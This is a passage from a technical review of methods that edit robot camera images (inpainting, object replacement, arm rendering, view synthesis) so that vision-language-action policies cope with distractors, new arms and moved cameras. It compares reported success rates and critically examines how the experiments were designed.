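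OpenVLA succeeded in every trial in the bare scene. Distractions lowered its success rate by 40 points, to about 60%, and BYOVLA raised it by 20 to 25 points, again with 15 trials per method. Hancock and colleagues say on the project's website that the edit helps OpenVLA achieve its nominal success rate, but in their paper it remained 15 to 20 points short.

OpenVLA's most common failure, with or without the edit, was to grasp the eggplant and then stop instead of lifting it. This never prevented success in the bare scene, so something in the edited image presumably still caused it. The lids that GPT-4o often left off its list, or traces of the inpainting, seem more likely causes than the timing of the probe. The probe ran only on the first image and could have missed objects that affect the policy only after the grasp, but removing every object on GPT-4o's list worked about equally well,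 which counts against that explanation.

The experimenters kept the camera and the distractors in the same positions throughout each test, so more trials would give a more precise success rate but would not show whether BYOVLA works with the orange on the other side of the carrot. In the Octo tests, they also gave the camera images a warmer tint to make the kitchen look more like Octo's training scenes. If they did this in the bare scene too, the 67% already includes the effect of a simple edit to the whole image.

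### CGVD in simulation

Song and colleagues could run many more trials because they worked in SimplerEnv, a simulator that imitates the Bridge scenes and the WidowX arm. They tested π0 and GR00T, another VLA, on putting a spoon on a towel and a carrot on a plate. They added 0 to 18 distractors, which resembled the target in some tests and were arbitrary objects in others. They ran 200 trials of each combination, 19,200 in all, and used matched random seeds to compare the policies with and without image editing.

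With 18 look-alikes around the spoon, CGVD raised π0's success rate from 43.0% to 77.5% (from 86 successes to 155). Chance can't plausibly explain a difference that large. The advantage grew as Song and colleagues added look-alikes, but it did not extend to the carrot task.

A separate test used distractors of the same kind as the target but with different properties, such as spoons of another colour. Song and colleagues gave π0 either a simple instruction, "put green spoon on towel", or a more complex one, "put spoon with green handle on towel". The table shows the success rates in percent.

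| Instruction and policy | No distractors | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, π0 alone | 86 | 80 | 73 | 68 | 75 |
| Simple, π0 with CGVD | 90 | 78 | 87 | 75 | 87 |
| Change in points | +4 | −2 | +14 | +7 | +12 |
| Complex, π0 alone | 85 | 74 | 69 | 64 | 57 |
| Complex, π0 with CGVD | 87 | 69 | 77 | 74 | 73 |
| Change in points | +2 | −5 | +8 | +10 | +16 |

CGVD did slightly worse with one distractor under both instructions. With 200 trials on each side, differences of up to about 9 points can arise by chance, so these losses and the gains of 7 and 8 points may not be real. The gains of 12 to 16 points are too large to dismiss as chance.

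Under the simple instruction, CGVD's success rate was 78%, 87%, 75% and 87% with one, two, three and four distractors. Swings of 12 points are larger than chance would usually produce over 200 independent trials. Some spoons, or some positions, probably cause far more trouble than others, which would make the number of distractors only a rough measure of difficulty.

The complex instruction also helps to explain how CGVD works. Without the edit, π0 has to identify the spoon with the green handle. CGVD shifts most of that task to SAM 3, and a correct edit leaves only one spoon in the image. Some of the gain therefore comes from adding a second model that is better at matching descriptions to objects. But if SAM 3 picks the wrong spoon, the edit may remove the right one, leaving π0 unable to select it.

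Song and colleagues compared CGVD only with the unedited policies, so these results don't show whether it works better than BYOVLA. The two sets of experiments used different policies and distractors. Both included a version of the carrot task, but their other tasks differed, and only the BYOVLA experiments used a physical arm.

### Other uses of inpainting

Inpainting can also reduce the influence of distractors without removing them. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models*, paint out the target instead. They run the policy on two images, the original and a copy without the carrot, and compare the probabilities of its actions. If an action is just as likely without the carrot, the policy isn't basing it on the carrot. Their method therefore favours actions that the carrot makes more likely. The new probability of an action *a* is

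*p*\*(*a*) = (1/*C*) · *p*(*a*) · (*p*(*a*) / *q*(*a*))ᵅ,

where *p* is the probability with the original image, *q* is the probability with the target painted out, and *C* makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The user sets α, which here is the strength of the correction. At α = 0 the policy behaves as usual.

Suppose the policy gives a 40% probability to moving left, towards the carrot, and 60% to moving right, towards a donut. With the carrot painted out, the probabilities are 10% and 90%. If α is 1, moving left scores 0.4 × (0.4/0.1) = 1.6 and moving right scores 0.6 × (0.6/0.9) = 0.4. Dividing the scores by their sum raises the probability of moving left from 40% to 80%.

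If the policy returns the same probabilities for both images, the ratio is 1 and the method changes nothing, so it can't correct a policy that has only memorised where the target usually stands, as some of the policies in *LIBERO-VPro* seem to have done. But the policy still sees the original image, so a flaw in the inpainting can distort the comparison but can't hide an object from the policy altogether.

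Wu and colleagues mark the target in the first image, by hand or with a detector, and a segmentation model tracks it through the later images. OpenVLA outputs action probabilities directly. Octo and π0 output only sampled actions, so the method estimates the probabilities from 24 samples per image. The estimate treats the seven numbers in an action as independent, which is a simplification because an arm's sideways and downward movements are often correlated.

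Wu and colleagues tested the method on nine simulated tasks, with 300 trials per task. When a detector marked the target, the average success rate rose from 16.8% to 25.3% for OpenVLA, from 13.8% to 17.9% for Octo and from 63.9% to 69.6% for π0. Octo's success rate rose from 12.0% to 20.7% on the carrot task, where π0's barely changed, but fell from 31.0% to 21.0% at closing a drawer. The best strength ranged from 0.2 for π0 to 1.0 for Octo, so a new policy would probably need its own tuning. LaMa gave the best results for all three policies, but two much older inpainting algorithms came close.

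The method raised π0's success rate by an average of 108% across six tasks on a physical arm, with 20 trials per task. This is a relative gain, which can look large when the starting rate is low, as in cube stacking, where success doubled from one trial in 20 to two. The scenes contained bottles, baskets and other clutter. Wu and colleagues also report improvements with unfamiliar distractors, table textures and lighting. The method therefore seems useful beyond simulation, although tasks took 24% longer on average.

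*Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions* paints out unfamiliar objects before its world model predicts the outcome of a plan, because these objects can make the predicted arm movements unrealistic. It then inserts the objects into the predicted images at their estimated depth. Software can then reject any plan in which the arm would pass through one of them.

Image edits can also defend against adversarial patches, which are printed patterns designed to mislead a model. *RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the policy's attention and the known position of the arm to locate a patch, then blurs, covers or inpaints it. In simulation, one type of patch lowered OpenVLA's success rate from 68.8% to zero, and RECLAIM restored it to 52.9%. Inpainting alone restored it to 47.9%. When there was no attack, the defence reduced success on the longest tasks from 50% to 30%, though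 with few trials. Nobody appears to have published a test of this kind of patch removal on a physical robot.

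## Replacing what is unfamiliar with what the policy was trained on

An edit can replace unfamiliar things in the image with ones the policy saw in training, rather than removing them. Existing methods replace task objects, the robot, the whole background or the camera's viewpoint. The policy's output is based on the edited image, but the arm moves in the real scene, so each method needs a way to apply that output there.

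### Task objects

Miyashita, Gahtidis and colleagues (2023), in *ROSO*, replaced objects for CLIPort, a policy that follows written instructions to pick things up and put them down. CLIPort receives a top-down image of a table with a depth value for each pixel. It returns two points, one for picking and one for placing. Given the instruction "pick the lion figure in a brown box", and no lion in the training data, ROSO works as follows:

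1. A detector and a segmentation model find the lion and produce its mask.
2. The software rewrites the instruction to name an object from CLIPort's training data, such as a rhino figure.
3. Stable Diffusion, an image generator guided by text, paints a rhino inside the lion's mask.
4. CLIPort processes the new image and instruction and returns its two points.
5. The arm picks and places at those points on the real table.

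The points remain valid because the painted rhino fills the lion's outline and ROSO keeps the original depth values. A point in the middle of the rhino is also in the middle of the lion, at the correct height. The simulated arm had a suction gripper, which needs only one suitable spot. The swap would probably cause more errors with a two-finger gripper, since a policy may choose a different angle for a rhino than for a lion.

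Miyashita and colleagues chose replacement colours by recording how often CLIPort succeeded with each pair of block and bowl colours. For example, they changed an orange block to brown when it had to go in a red bowl. They first replaced each unfamiliar object with the training object closest in meaning, which they found using a language model. This recovered 30% of failed runs. Replacing every unfamiliar object with the same familiar one worked better, and the best choice, a Spider-Man figure, recovered 45%. A striped towel was also effective because its colour and texture identify it regardless of its outline.

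The table shows how many of 100 simulated runs failed.

| Task and what is unfamiliar | Familiar version | Unfamiliar, unedited | Unfamiliar, with ROSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block in bowl, new colours | 30 | 57 | 41 |
| Object in box, new objects | 13 | 29 | 16 |
| Object in box, new background colour | 13 | 91 | 39 |
| Object in box, new objects and background | 13 | 96 | 70 |

In the test with a new background, ROSO recovered 52 of 91 failures, which is its headline gain of 57%. This raised the success rate from 9% to 61%. CLIPort's training scenes all had a plain dark grey background, so ROSO could restore the exact background colour, whereas BYOVLA has to try neutral colours at random.

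These figures probably overstate what ROSO would achieve in use. Miyashita and colleagues edited and repeated only the runs that had failed, so no edit could turn a success into a failure. A robot in use would have to edit every run, because failures can't be identified in advance. The colour choices also came from the runs that supplied the failures, and the Spider-Man figure appears to be the best of several replacements tried on the test task.

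A replacement can also create ambiguity. If the edit turns an orange block brown and another brown block is on the table, CLIPort can't tell which one to pick. Stable Diffusion's replacements also vary from one image to the next. CLIPort needs only one image for each pick and place, but Octo processes a stream of images, and a carrot that changed shape during the approach could disrupt it. Miyashita and colleagues leave consistency across images to future work.

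### The robot

A new arm looks different and may also move differently in response to the same command. Chen, Hari and colleagues (2024), in *Mirage*, address both problems. Suppose a policy learned on a Franka arm and its owner now has a UR5. For each camera image, Mirage does the following:

1. It uses the UR5's joint angles and 3D model to calculate which pixels the arm covers.
2. It enlarges this mask and fills it with a simple inpainting algorithm that works inwards from the edges.
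3. It calculates the joint angles that would put the Franka's gripper in the same position and orientation, and draws a rendering of the Franka in that pose.
4. The policy receives the edited image and returns a movement for the gripper.
5. A model fitted to the Franka demonstrations predicts where that command would have taken the Franka's gripper, and the UR5 moves its own gripper there.

Chen and colleagues tested the last step separately, using policies that received exact positions instead of images. In a simulated stacking task, a UR5e with the Franka's gripper succeeded in 96% of trials when it moved to the predicted position, but in only 36% when it carried out the same command directly.

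The simulator can also render the Franka perfectly in place of the UR5e, which gives the ideal image *o*\* that a real camera can't record. The test can therefore separate the effects of flaws in the edit from those of differences between the arms. The table shows success rates in percent for policies that received only images. The UR5e used its own gripper.

| Task | Franka | UR5e, no image edit | UR5e, Mirage | UR5e, perfect image |
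|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a block | 99 | 27 | 96 | 96 |
| Stack blocks | 97 | 0 | 48 | 93 |
| Move a can | 60 | 0 | 24 | 51 |
| Assemble two pieces | 90 | 17 | 40 | 87 |
| Fit a square peg | 77 | 3 | 20 | 48 |

On the stacking task, changing the arm lowered the success rate by 4 points, and imperfections in the edit lowered it by another 45. Chen and colleagues report that Mirage loses less than 25% compared with the perfect image on most tasks, but the loss exceeds 25% on four of the five tasks here. The edit worked better for policies that also received the gripper's pose as numbers, which succeeded with Mirage 80% of the time on stacking and 100% on assembly. All of Mirage's success rates in simulation are multiples of 4%, which suggests 25 trials each, so a gap of 20 points could be due to chance.

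On physical robots, Chen and colleagues moved policies that used both images and the gripper's pose from a Franka to a UR5. Success stayed at 90% for putting a toy tiger in a bowl, but fell from 80% to 60% for opening a drawer, from 80% to 50% for stacking cups, and from 60% to 30% for closing a pepper in a toaster. The gripper also changed for the drawer and cup tasks, but not for the other two. The rates are all multiples of 10%, so there were probably ten trials per task.

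Editing the image alone gave no successes on any of the four tasks, because the two robots measure the gripper's rotation differently and the policy still received misleading rotation values. Correcting those values alone gave 50% success on the tiger task and zero on the rest. For policies that received only images, editing the image raised success from zero to between 20% and 60%.

### Editing the training images as well

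ROSO and Mirage edit images only at run time, so the edited images have to resemble the ordinary images the policy was trained on. Developers can instead apply the same edit to the demonstrations before training. The policy then receives ρ(*o*) both in training and in use, so an edited image only has to resemble other edited images. A crude edit can work well if it is equally crude in both. However, editing the demonstrations requires access to the originals and retraining the policy.

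*SHADOW* (Lepert, Doshi and Bohg, 2025) uses this approach to move a policy between robot arms. In each training image, it blacks out the original arm and the area the new arm would cover with its gripper in the same pose. At run time, it blacks out the new arm and the area the original would cover. The black area combines the outlines of both arms in each case, so the images match whichever arm is present.

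Both outlines are necessary. When Lepert and colleagues blacked out only the arm that was present, a simulated stacking policy succeeded in 94% of 100 trials on the original arm, but in only 2% on a UR5e and 0% on an IIWA. With both outlines blacked out, the rates were 98%, 97% and 97%. The unfamiliar shape of the blacked-out arm was evidently enough to make the policy fail.

The arm's colours and texture seem to matter little, since policies trained and tested with the arm as a plain silhouette did about as well as those that used ordinary images. This is consistent with *VLA-Trace*, where replacing the robot with background made OpenVLA fail much more often. Unlike background, a silhouette still shows where the arm is, and Shadow's policies were trained on silhouettes.

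Lepert and colleagues also tested Shadow on physical arms, with 300 demonstrations per task and 50 trials for each task and change of hardware. On average, Shadow succeeded more than twice as often as Mirage. With a UR5e as the new arm, it matched the original arm's results on two of four tasks. The comparison with Mirage favours Shadow in one respect, because Shadow's policy was trained for that particular new arm and Mirage's wasn't. Using Shadow on a third arm would require another training run, but no new demonstrations.

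### The whole background

Mirjalili, Jülg and colleagues (2025), in *Augmented Reality for RObots (ARRO)*, keep only the gripper and the task objects and replace everything else with a fixed picture. In the first image of a trial, a detector finds the objects by name. Detectors are less reliable at finding grippers, so a segmentation model divides the image into numbered regions and GPT-4o identifies those that contain the gripper's fingers. Another segmentation model, SAM 2, then tracks the selected areas through the trial. The edited image at time *t* is

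*Ĩ*ₜ = *S*ₜ ⊙ *I*ₜ + (1 − *S*ₜ) ⊙ *B*,

where *I*ₜ is the camera image, *B* is the fixed background and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The mask *S*ₜ is 1 on the gripper and task objects and 0 elsewhere. In the carrot kitchen, the policy would receive an image of a gripper, a carrot and a plate on a coloured grid. The orange, the yellow tiles and most of the arm would be gone.

Removing most of the arm from the images also makes it easier to use a policy on a different robot. Mirjalili and colleagues trained three policies to pick up a cube with a simulated FR3 arm, then tested them on a UR5e. They compared ordinary images with images on a black background and images on the grid. The table shows success rates in percent over 100 episodes.

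| Policy | Image | Training arm | New arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | Unedited | 95 | 0 |
| Diffusion policy | Black background | 15 | 12 |
| Diffusion policy | Grid | 100 | 99 |
| Octo | Unedited | 17 | 12 |
| Octo | Black background | 8 | 7 |
| Octo | Grid | 16 | 14 |
| OpenVLA | Unedited | 14 | 4 |
| OpenVLA | Black background | 50 | 36 |
| OpenVLA | Grid | 51 | 41 |

A diffusion policy generates actions by gradually refining random noise. With the grid, it worked almost as well on the new arm as on the old one. The black background's 12% is weak evidence about the effect of changing arms, because that policy already failed 85% of the time on the arm it trained on. The grid made almost no difference to Octo, which did poorly throughout. Mirjalili and colleagues suggest that Octo and OpenVLA still had some success on the new arm because their earlier training data included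 UR5 robots.

Mirjalili and colleagues ran tests on a physical arm in which they changed the background, the table texture and the robot's appearance, and added irrelevant objects. In ten trials per task and method, the diffusion policy did better with the grid than with a black background or unedited images on all four tasks. On the picking task in an altered scene, the grid raised the success rate from zero to 40% for both Octo and OpenVLA. In the original scene, they had reached 50% and 60% without the edit.

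ARRO can also choose between similar objects. For the instruction to push "the blue cube that is farther from the yellow cube", GPT-4o finds the right cube and the edit removes the other blue one. As with CGVD and the green-handled spoon, part of the gain comes from having a second model identify the object.

ARRO improves robustness without retraining, as Mirjalili and colleagues describe it, only if the policy has already learned from ARRO's edited images. The downloadable version of Octo, for example, has never trained on images of carrots against a coloured grid. Mirjalili and colleagues therefore applied the equation to every training image, trained their diffusion policies on the results, and fine-tuned all the weights of Octo and OpenVLA for 20,000 steps. After this training, a single policy can be used with many backgrounds and arms, whereas Shadow needs a separate policy for each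 new arm.

ARRO assumes that all task objects are visible in the first image. The experiments used gripper fingers in a conspicuous colour, and other grippers may be harder to segment. ARRO leaves the task objects unchanged, so it can't correct a strong reflection on the plate or a carrot of an unfamiliar colour.

### The camera's viewpoint

After someone knocks the camera, view synthesis can redraw the entire image as the camera would have recorded it from its old position. Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *HOMEWARD*, do this without measuring where the camera has moved. They start with one reference image from the old position. A pretrained network called VGGT compares it with the new image and estimates the camera's movement and the depth of every pixel. Each pixel *u* in the new image then moves to

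*u*\* = Π(*K*₀ *T* [*D*(*u*) *K*⁻¹ *u*]).

*K*⁻¹ turns the pixel into a direction from the moved camera, and the depth *D*(*u*) gives the distance to the surface in that direction. *T* converts the surface point into the old camera's coordinates, and *K*₀ and Π convert it back into a pixel.

Depth errors put pixels in the wrong place. Suppose a camera with a focal length of 500 pixels has moved 10 cm sideways. A point 1 m away should shift by 500 × 0.1/1 = 50 pixels. If the network estimates its distance as 1.25 m, the point shifts by only 40 pixels. When neighbouring points have different errors, they separate and the object looks torn.

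This happened to the robot arm, which is thin and shiny and had moved since the reference image. Lyu and colleagues therefore draw the arm separately, from its 3D model and measured joint angles, and place it over the redrawn scene. They tested each step with OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, on simulated tasks, running one episode for each of 408 altered camera settings.

| Image given to the policy | Success rate (%) |
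|---|---|
| Moved camera, unedited | 79.7 |
| Warped as if the scene were flat | 70.8 |
| Redrawn with exact depth and camera position | 90.4 |
| Redrawn with estimated depth and camera position | 72.8 |
| The same, with the arm drawn from its 3D model | 91.4 |

Redrawing the scene with estimated depth was worse than doing nothing, but adding the rendered arm recovered about as much performance as exact measurements did. Lyu and colleagues also examined why moving the camera caused failures. The policies' first planned movements pointed within 1–4° of the right direction, but their length was wrong by 17–28%. Redrawing the image with exact measurements cut the length error to 3–10%.

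Across all 1,599 camera changes in LIBERO-Plus, Homeward raised success from 62.5% to 77.6% for OpenVLA-OFT, from 76.5% to 95.1% for π0.5, from 68.0% to 91.2% for π0, and from 3.6% to 26.4% for the original OpenVLA. Editing the image can therefore reverse part of the large drop in success that camera changes cause on this benchmark, at least in simulation.

After the camera moves, it can't record everything it could before. On average, pixels from the current image filled 70% of the redrawn view, and this fell to 59% when the camera had turned by more than 30°. The rest came from the reference image. If the reference image shows a plate on the left, and the left side is now out of view, the policy could receive an image of a plate that is no longer there.

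*AnyCamVLA* (Heo, Woo and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a neural network that generates the old view without first estimating depth. It needs the exact positions and lens settings of both the old and the new cameras. On LIBERO, it raised π0.5's average success rate from 69.9% to 94.5% and OpenVLA-OFT's from 62.1% to 85.6%. With the largest camera displacements, up to 15 cm and 60°, π0.5's success rate rose from 45.0% to 92.5%. The method also works for wrist cameras, raising π0.5's success rate from 28.6% to 88.6% on LIBERO's longest tasks when the wrist camera was moved.

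Heo and colleagues call their method zero-shot because the policy needs no new training, but they did fine-tune the view-synthesis network on 491 simulated scenes, each from 64 viewpoints. The objects and textures differed from those in the tests, but the robot and workspace layout were the same. *GS-VLA* (2026) also trains a separate network, which represents the scene as soft coloured blobs and specialises in small displacements around the training position.

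View synthesis can also stand in for a missing camera. In *Imagination at Inference*, Ding, Duan and colleagues (2025) trained policies on images from a fixed camera and a wrist camera, then removed the wrist camera and generated its view from the fixed camera's image. The generated view is only a guess at anything the gripper hides from the fixed camera, but it can present what is visible in a form that the policy learned to use.

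Ding and colleagues tested this on a physical arm picking plastic strawberries. A policy that used only the fixed camera succeeded in 3 of 10 trials. A policy trained with both the fixed camera and a wrist camera succeeded in 6 of 10 with the generated wrist view and 8 of 10 with the real one. With ten trials each, the difference between 3 and 6 could easily be due to chance. In simulation, they used the generated view only to repeat trials that had failed without it, so, as with ROSO, the reported success rate could not go down. Each generated image took about 16.5 seconds, which is far too slow for continuous control.

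### The visual style

An image can also differ from the training data in its overall style, as when a policy trained in a simulator receives photographs of a real room. ARRO's grid helps little with this difference. Mirjalili and colleagues tested the opposite case, running policies trained on real images in a simulator. With the grid, the diffusion policy still failed in all 100 episodes, while Octo succeeded in 2% and OpenVLA in 22%. The cube and gripper still had an unfamiliar style, and Mirjalili and colleagues also attribute the diffusion policy's failure to its smaller training set.

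VR-Goggles, a 2019 method by Zhang, Tai and colleagues, uses style transfer to make whole camera images look like those from the simulator in which the policy trained, according to Mirjalili and colleagues. Developers more often vary the simulator's images so that the policy learns to cope with real ones. VR-Goggles instead edits the real images, and ROSO later applied this idea to individual objects.

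### What each method needs

The methods differ most in the information and data they require. Camera calibration here means measuring a camera's lens settings and its position relative to the robot or another camera.

| Method | Camera calibration | Robot model | Depth | Other data | Must the policy train on edited images? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSO | Only what CLIPort itself needs | No | From CLIPort's own input | List of familiar objects and colours | No |
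| Mirage | Training and new set-ups | Both arms | Only to correct a moved camera | Demonstrations, to model the training arm's movements | No |
| Shadow | Training and new set-ups | Both arms | No, but it helps when objects hide the arm | All training images | Yes, for each new arm |
| ARRO | No | No | No | All training images | Yes |
| Homeward | Training camera only | One arm | Estimated from the image | One image from the training camera | No |
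| AnyCamVLA | Old and new cameras | No | No | Images of many scenes from several viewpoints | No |
| Ding and colleagues | Fixed and wrist cameras | No | No | Paired images from both cameras | No, but it must train with a real wrist camera |

*GS-VLA* needs the new camera's position and depth measurements, according to Lyu and colleagues. VR-Goggles needs images that show the simulator's style.

Calibration also has to be accurate. With random errors of around 1 cm and 5° in the camera's position and angle, Shadow's success rate on a physical mug task fell from 98% to 64%, and doubling the errors reduced it to 20%, with 25 trials each. Mirage's success rate on the tiger task fell from 90% to 80% when its masks and rendered arm were about 10 pixels out of place, and to 50% at 30 pixels. Homeward lost at most 3.2 points from an error of 1 cm and 1°, but the rotation was much smaller than in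 the Shadow test, and the trials were simulated.

Someone who has downloaded a policy without its demonstrations cannot use Shadow or ARRO, and missing calibration data can rule out Mirage and Homeward too. Lepert and colleagues report that only 46% of the data in Open X-Embodiment, a large shared collection of robot demonstrations, includes camera calibration.

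## When the edit itself takes the image outside the training distribution

Painting the orange out of the camera image removes one difference from the training data, but the generated patch of counter is a new difference. An edit helps only if the new difference harms the policy less than the old one did. Let *S* be the policy's success rate with a given kind of image, *o* the unedited image, ρ(*o*) the edited image and *o*\* the ideal image without the shift. The edit changes the success rate by

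*S*(ρ(*o*)) − *S*(*o*) = [*S*(*o*\*) − *S*(*o*)] − [*S*(*o*\*) − *S*(ρ(*o*))].

The first bracket is the original harm, the loss that the shift causes without an edit. The second is the remaining harm, which includes the effects of artefacts and of anything the edit missed. In Mirage's simulated stacking task, success was 93% with the perfect image, 48% with the edited one and 0% with the unedited one, so the original harm was 93 percentage points and the remaining harm was 45.

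Few experiments include all three numbers. With 18 look-alikes around the spoon, Song and colleagues measured 43.0% success without CGVD and 77.5% with it. The nearest available figure for the ideal image is π0's 86% on a similar instruction with no distractors. Compared with that figure, success was about 43 points lower without CGVD and about 9 points lower with it. Inpainting may not account for the whole 9-point gap, because the arm can still bump into a fork that was removed from the image, and SAM 3 may have overlooked some objects.

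A sham edit would isolate the harm from inpainting. In a familiar, bare kitchen, the software would mask and refill empty patches of counter. There would be no shift to remove, so any drop in success must come from the edit. CGVD's trials with no distractors come close to this test, and success didn't drop. But CGVD had almost nothing to paint out in these trials except the robot, which it then copied back, so they are weak evidence about the effect of large fills.

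Developers can also compare the policy's actions without running the robot. *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (2026) describes a test of software that restores corrupted camera images. The test runs an unchanged π0.5, with the same random noise each time, on clean, corrupted and restored versions of each image and measures how much the actions differ from those for the clean image. Changing only the noise changed the actions by 0.65°, which gives a scale for judging the other differences.

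The same test would work for object removal. A developer could photograph the counter with and without the orange, paint the orange out of the first photograph, and compare the policy's actions on all three images. Comparing actions this way would miss errors that build up over a trial, so *Beyond Appearance Shifts* (2026), which tests how frozen VLAs respond to edited scenes and instructions, uses task success as its main measure and differences in actions only as supporting evidence. It also checks that a policy's behaviour changes when an edit changes the meaning of the task, because a policy that ignored its camera would otherwise look robust.

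### Emptying the scene

Hancock and colleagues tested BYOVLA without its sensitivity probe, so that it painted out everything on GPT-4o's list. On the carrot task, only the version with the probe brought Octo back to its nominal success rate. In the trial they illustrate, the version without the probe also removed the knife and the cup, which the version with the probe had left in the image, and the arm failed.

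Hancock and colleagues think the likely cause is a distribution shift from the inpainting. Octo's training scenes contained distractors, so an image without any may differ from its training data. But Octo reached its nominal 67% in a kitchen that really was bare, so the absence of distractors can't be the whole explanation. Flaws in the extra inpainted patches seem a more likely cause. The knife and the cup barely affected Octo's actions, so removing them gained little and created two more places where the inpainting could look wrong.

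Chance may also have contributed. In another experiment, Hancock and colleagues changed the probe's sampling method, and the edit-everything version did slightly better than before, even though it doesn't use the probe.

The two versions helped OpenVLA about equally on the eggplant task. GPT-4o often missed the silver lids, so the edit-everything version may never have emptied the scene. The probe may also have flagged nearly every object on the list, in which case the two versions made almost the same edits. Or OpenVLA may tolerate flaws in the edited images better than Octo does, because it has 7 billion weights and Octo has 93 million. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations, and the only evidence that removing everything does harm comes from Octo.

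### Crude fills and damaged objects

Song and colleagues tested how much each part of CGVD matters by changing or removing one part at a time. They ran 200 trials of each version, using π0 on the spoon task with 18 look-alikes.

| Version | Success rate (%) | Share of CGVD's gain kept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 43.0 | 0 |
| Complete CGVD | 77.5 | 100 |
| Flat average colour instead of LaMa's fill | 56.5 | 39 |
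| No check for look-alikes mistaken for the target | 65.0 | 64 |
| No protection for the robot | 73.0 | 87 |

The flat colour and LaMa's fill hide the same objects, so the 21-point gap between them comes from the appearance of the fill. This is the clearest measurement of harm from an artefact in any of these experiments. Song and colleagues attribute it to the stark edges of the flat patches, which they compare to adversarial patches, but they didn't test this explanation. π0 may instead be reacting to the fork's outline, which a fork-shaped patch preserves. Covering the forks with flat rectangles would help separate the two explanations, because it would remove the outline but keep the sharp edges.

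Even so, the flat colour gave a success rate 13.5 points higher than no edit. An obvious artefact can be worth accepting if the object it hides would lower the success rate more than the artefact does.

Flat patches can greatly reduce a robot's performance when there is no harmful object to hide. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) added a black rectangle to OpenVLA's images in five simulated tasks. Successes fell from 57 to 17 out of 100 episodes. The rectangle could cover the target or the gripper, so missing information may explain some of the drop.

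An edit can also damage what the policy needs to see. Without the check for look-alikes, CGVD sometimes painted out the spoon itself, and a better inpainting network would only have hidden the spoon more convincingly.

When CGVD ran without protection for the robot, the stored background occasionally covered part of the arm, and Song and colleagues report erratic movements. The loss of 4.5 points could be due to chance. It is also far smaller than the 69 points that OpenVLA lost in *VLA-Trace* when background replaced the whole robot, which suggests that CGVD rarely hides much of the arm even without this protection.

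### Removing useful context

On the carrot task, the policy did slightly but consistently worse with CGVD than with unedited images. Song and colleagues suggest that clutter may give the policy useful reference points, or that inpainting may have introduced artefacts that distorted the apparent layout of the scene.

The tests of CGVD's individual parts used only the spoon task, so they can't show which explanation is right. A simulator could separate the two by leaving the distractors on the table but not drawing them in the policy's image, which would remove them from view without inpainting. If π0 did as badly with this image as with CGVD's, lost context would explain the result, while better performance would mean that flaws in the inpainting were at least partly responsible.

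Artefacts alone could explain the loss. Moderate clutter didn't harm the unedited policies on this task, so removing it with CGVD couldn't help, and even a small flaw in the edit would make performance worse overall. The spoon task was different because the look-alikes caused π0 to fail many trials. This explanation fits Octo's result less well, because distractors lowered its score by about 40 points and removing them could have helped a lot.

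ARRO gives better evidence that backgrounds can be useful, because Mirjalili and colleagues trained each policy on the same kind of edited image it later received. Even so, in simulation the diffusion policy succeeded in 15% of episodes with a black background, compared with 100% with the grid. On a physical arm in the original scene, it succeeded in 5 of 10 trials with the black background and in all 10 with either the grid or the unedited image.

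Mirjalili and colleagues suggest that masking removes visual cues that help with the task. For example, the grid's fixed lines may make it easier to judge the gripper's position. But OpenVLA did equally well with both backgrounds in simulation, so policies differ in how much they need such cues. With a black background, a frozen policy that has never trained on edited images would lose these cues and also receive an unfamiliar image.

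The same experiments suggest that ARRO can lower success rates when nothing in the scene has changed. On the physical arm, the grid lowered Octo's success rate from 50% to 40% and OpenVLA's from 60% to 40%. With ten trials each, these are differences of only one and two trials.

### Inconsistent replacements

Replacing an object can add more shift than removing one, because the generator has to draw something recognizable inside the original outline. Miyashita and colleagues found that image editing caused more of ROSO's failures than any other step. When they prompted Stable Diffusion for a "Pepsi wild cherry box", a product in CLIPort's training data, it sometimes drew a can, sometimes a box, and sometimes a cherry beside a Pepsi logo. This inconsistency made CLIPort's performance unstable.

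Stable Diffusion also had trouble with shape. It tends to draw objects upright, so the result can look wrong when the original object lies on its side, and it struggled to fill complicated outlines and very small masks. Miyashita and colleagues dealt with the small masks by cropping the image around the object before passing it to the generator. With the same rule for choosing replacements, cropping let ROSO recover 30% of failed object-packing runs, up from 16%. For blocks and bowls, where the edit changed only the colour, the share rose from 20% to 22%.

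A well-drawn replacement object can also fail if it doesn't resemble the version in CLIPort's training data. Miyashita and colleagues note that badly drawn and unfamiliar objects lead to the same picking and placing errors, which makes the two causes hard to tell apart.

### Image-quality scores

It would be convenient if a standard image-quality score could show whether an edit is good enough. The most common scores compare an image with a reference:

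- PSNR and mean squared error (MSE) measure differences between individual pixels.
- SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and gives 1 for identical images.
- LPIPS compares the internal values that a neural network computes for each image, with lower scores for more similar images.
- FID compares two whole collections of images, again with lower scores for more similar ones.

Miyashita and colleagues calculated MSE, SSIM and FID between Stable Diffusion's objects and those in CLIPort's training data. They found no significant correlation between any of these scores and task success.

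We should expect this from scores that average over the whole image. Suppose an edit erases a carrot measuring 40 by 15 pixels from a 256-by-256 image and leaves everything else perfect. SSIM averages the scores of many small windows, typically 11 pixels wide, and only about 2% of them touch the carrot. Even if all of those score zero, the SSIM of the whole image is about 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, although the robot can no longer see the carrot.

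A score based on a neural network can miss other kinds of image changes. *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) found LPIPS too insensitive to fog-like changes, possibly because LPIPS relies on an image classifier, which should recognize an object in any light. A robot policy may react to changes that a classifier ignores.

SSIM and LPIPS improved along with task success in *Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions*. Inpainting unfamiliar objects raised the SSIM of the world model's predictions from 0.51 to 0.94 and lowered LPIPS from 0.17 to 0.04, while the robot's successes rose from 2 to 7 in ten trials. But these scores describe predicted images, not the edited camera image, and they benefit from the step that pastes the removed objects back in. With those objects excluded from the comparison, SSIM rose only from 0.63 to 0.79. Two methods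 are also too few to establish a correlation.

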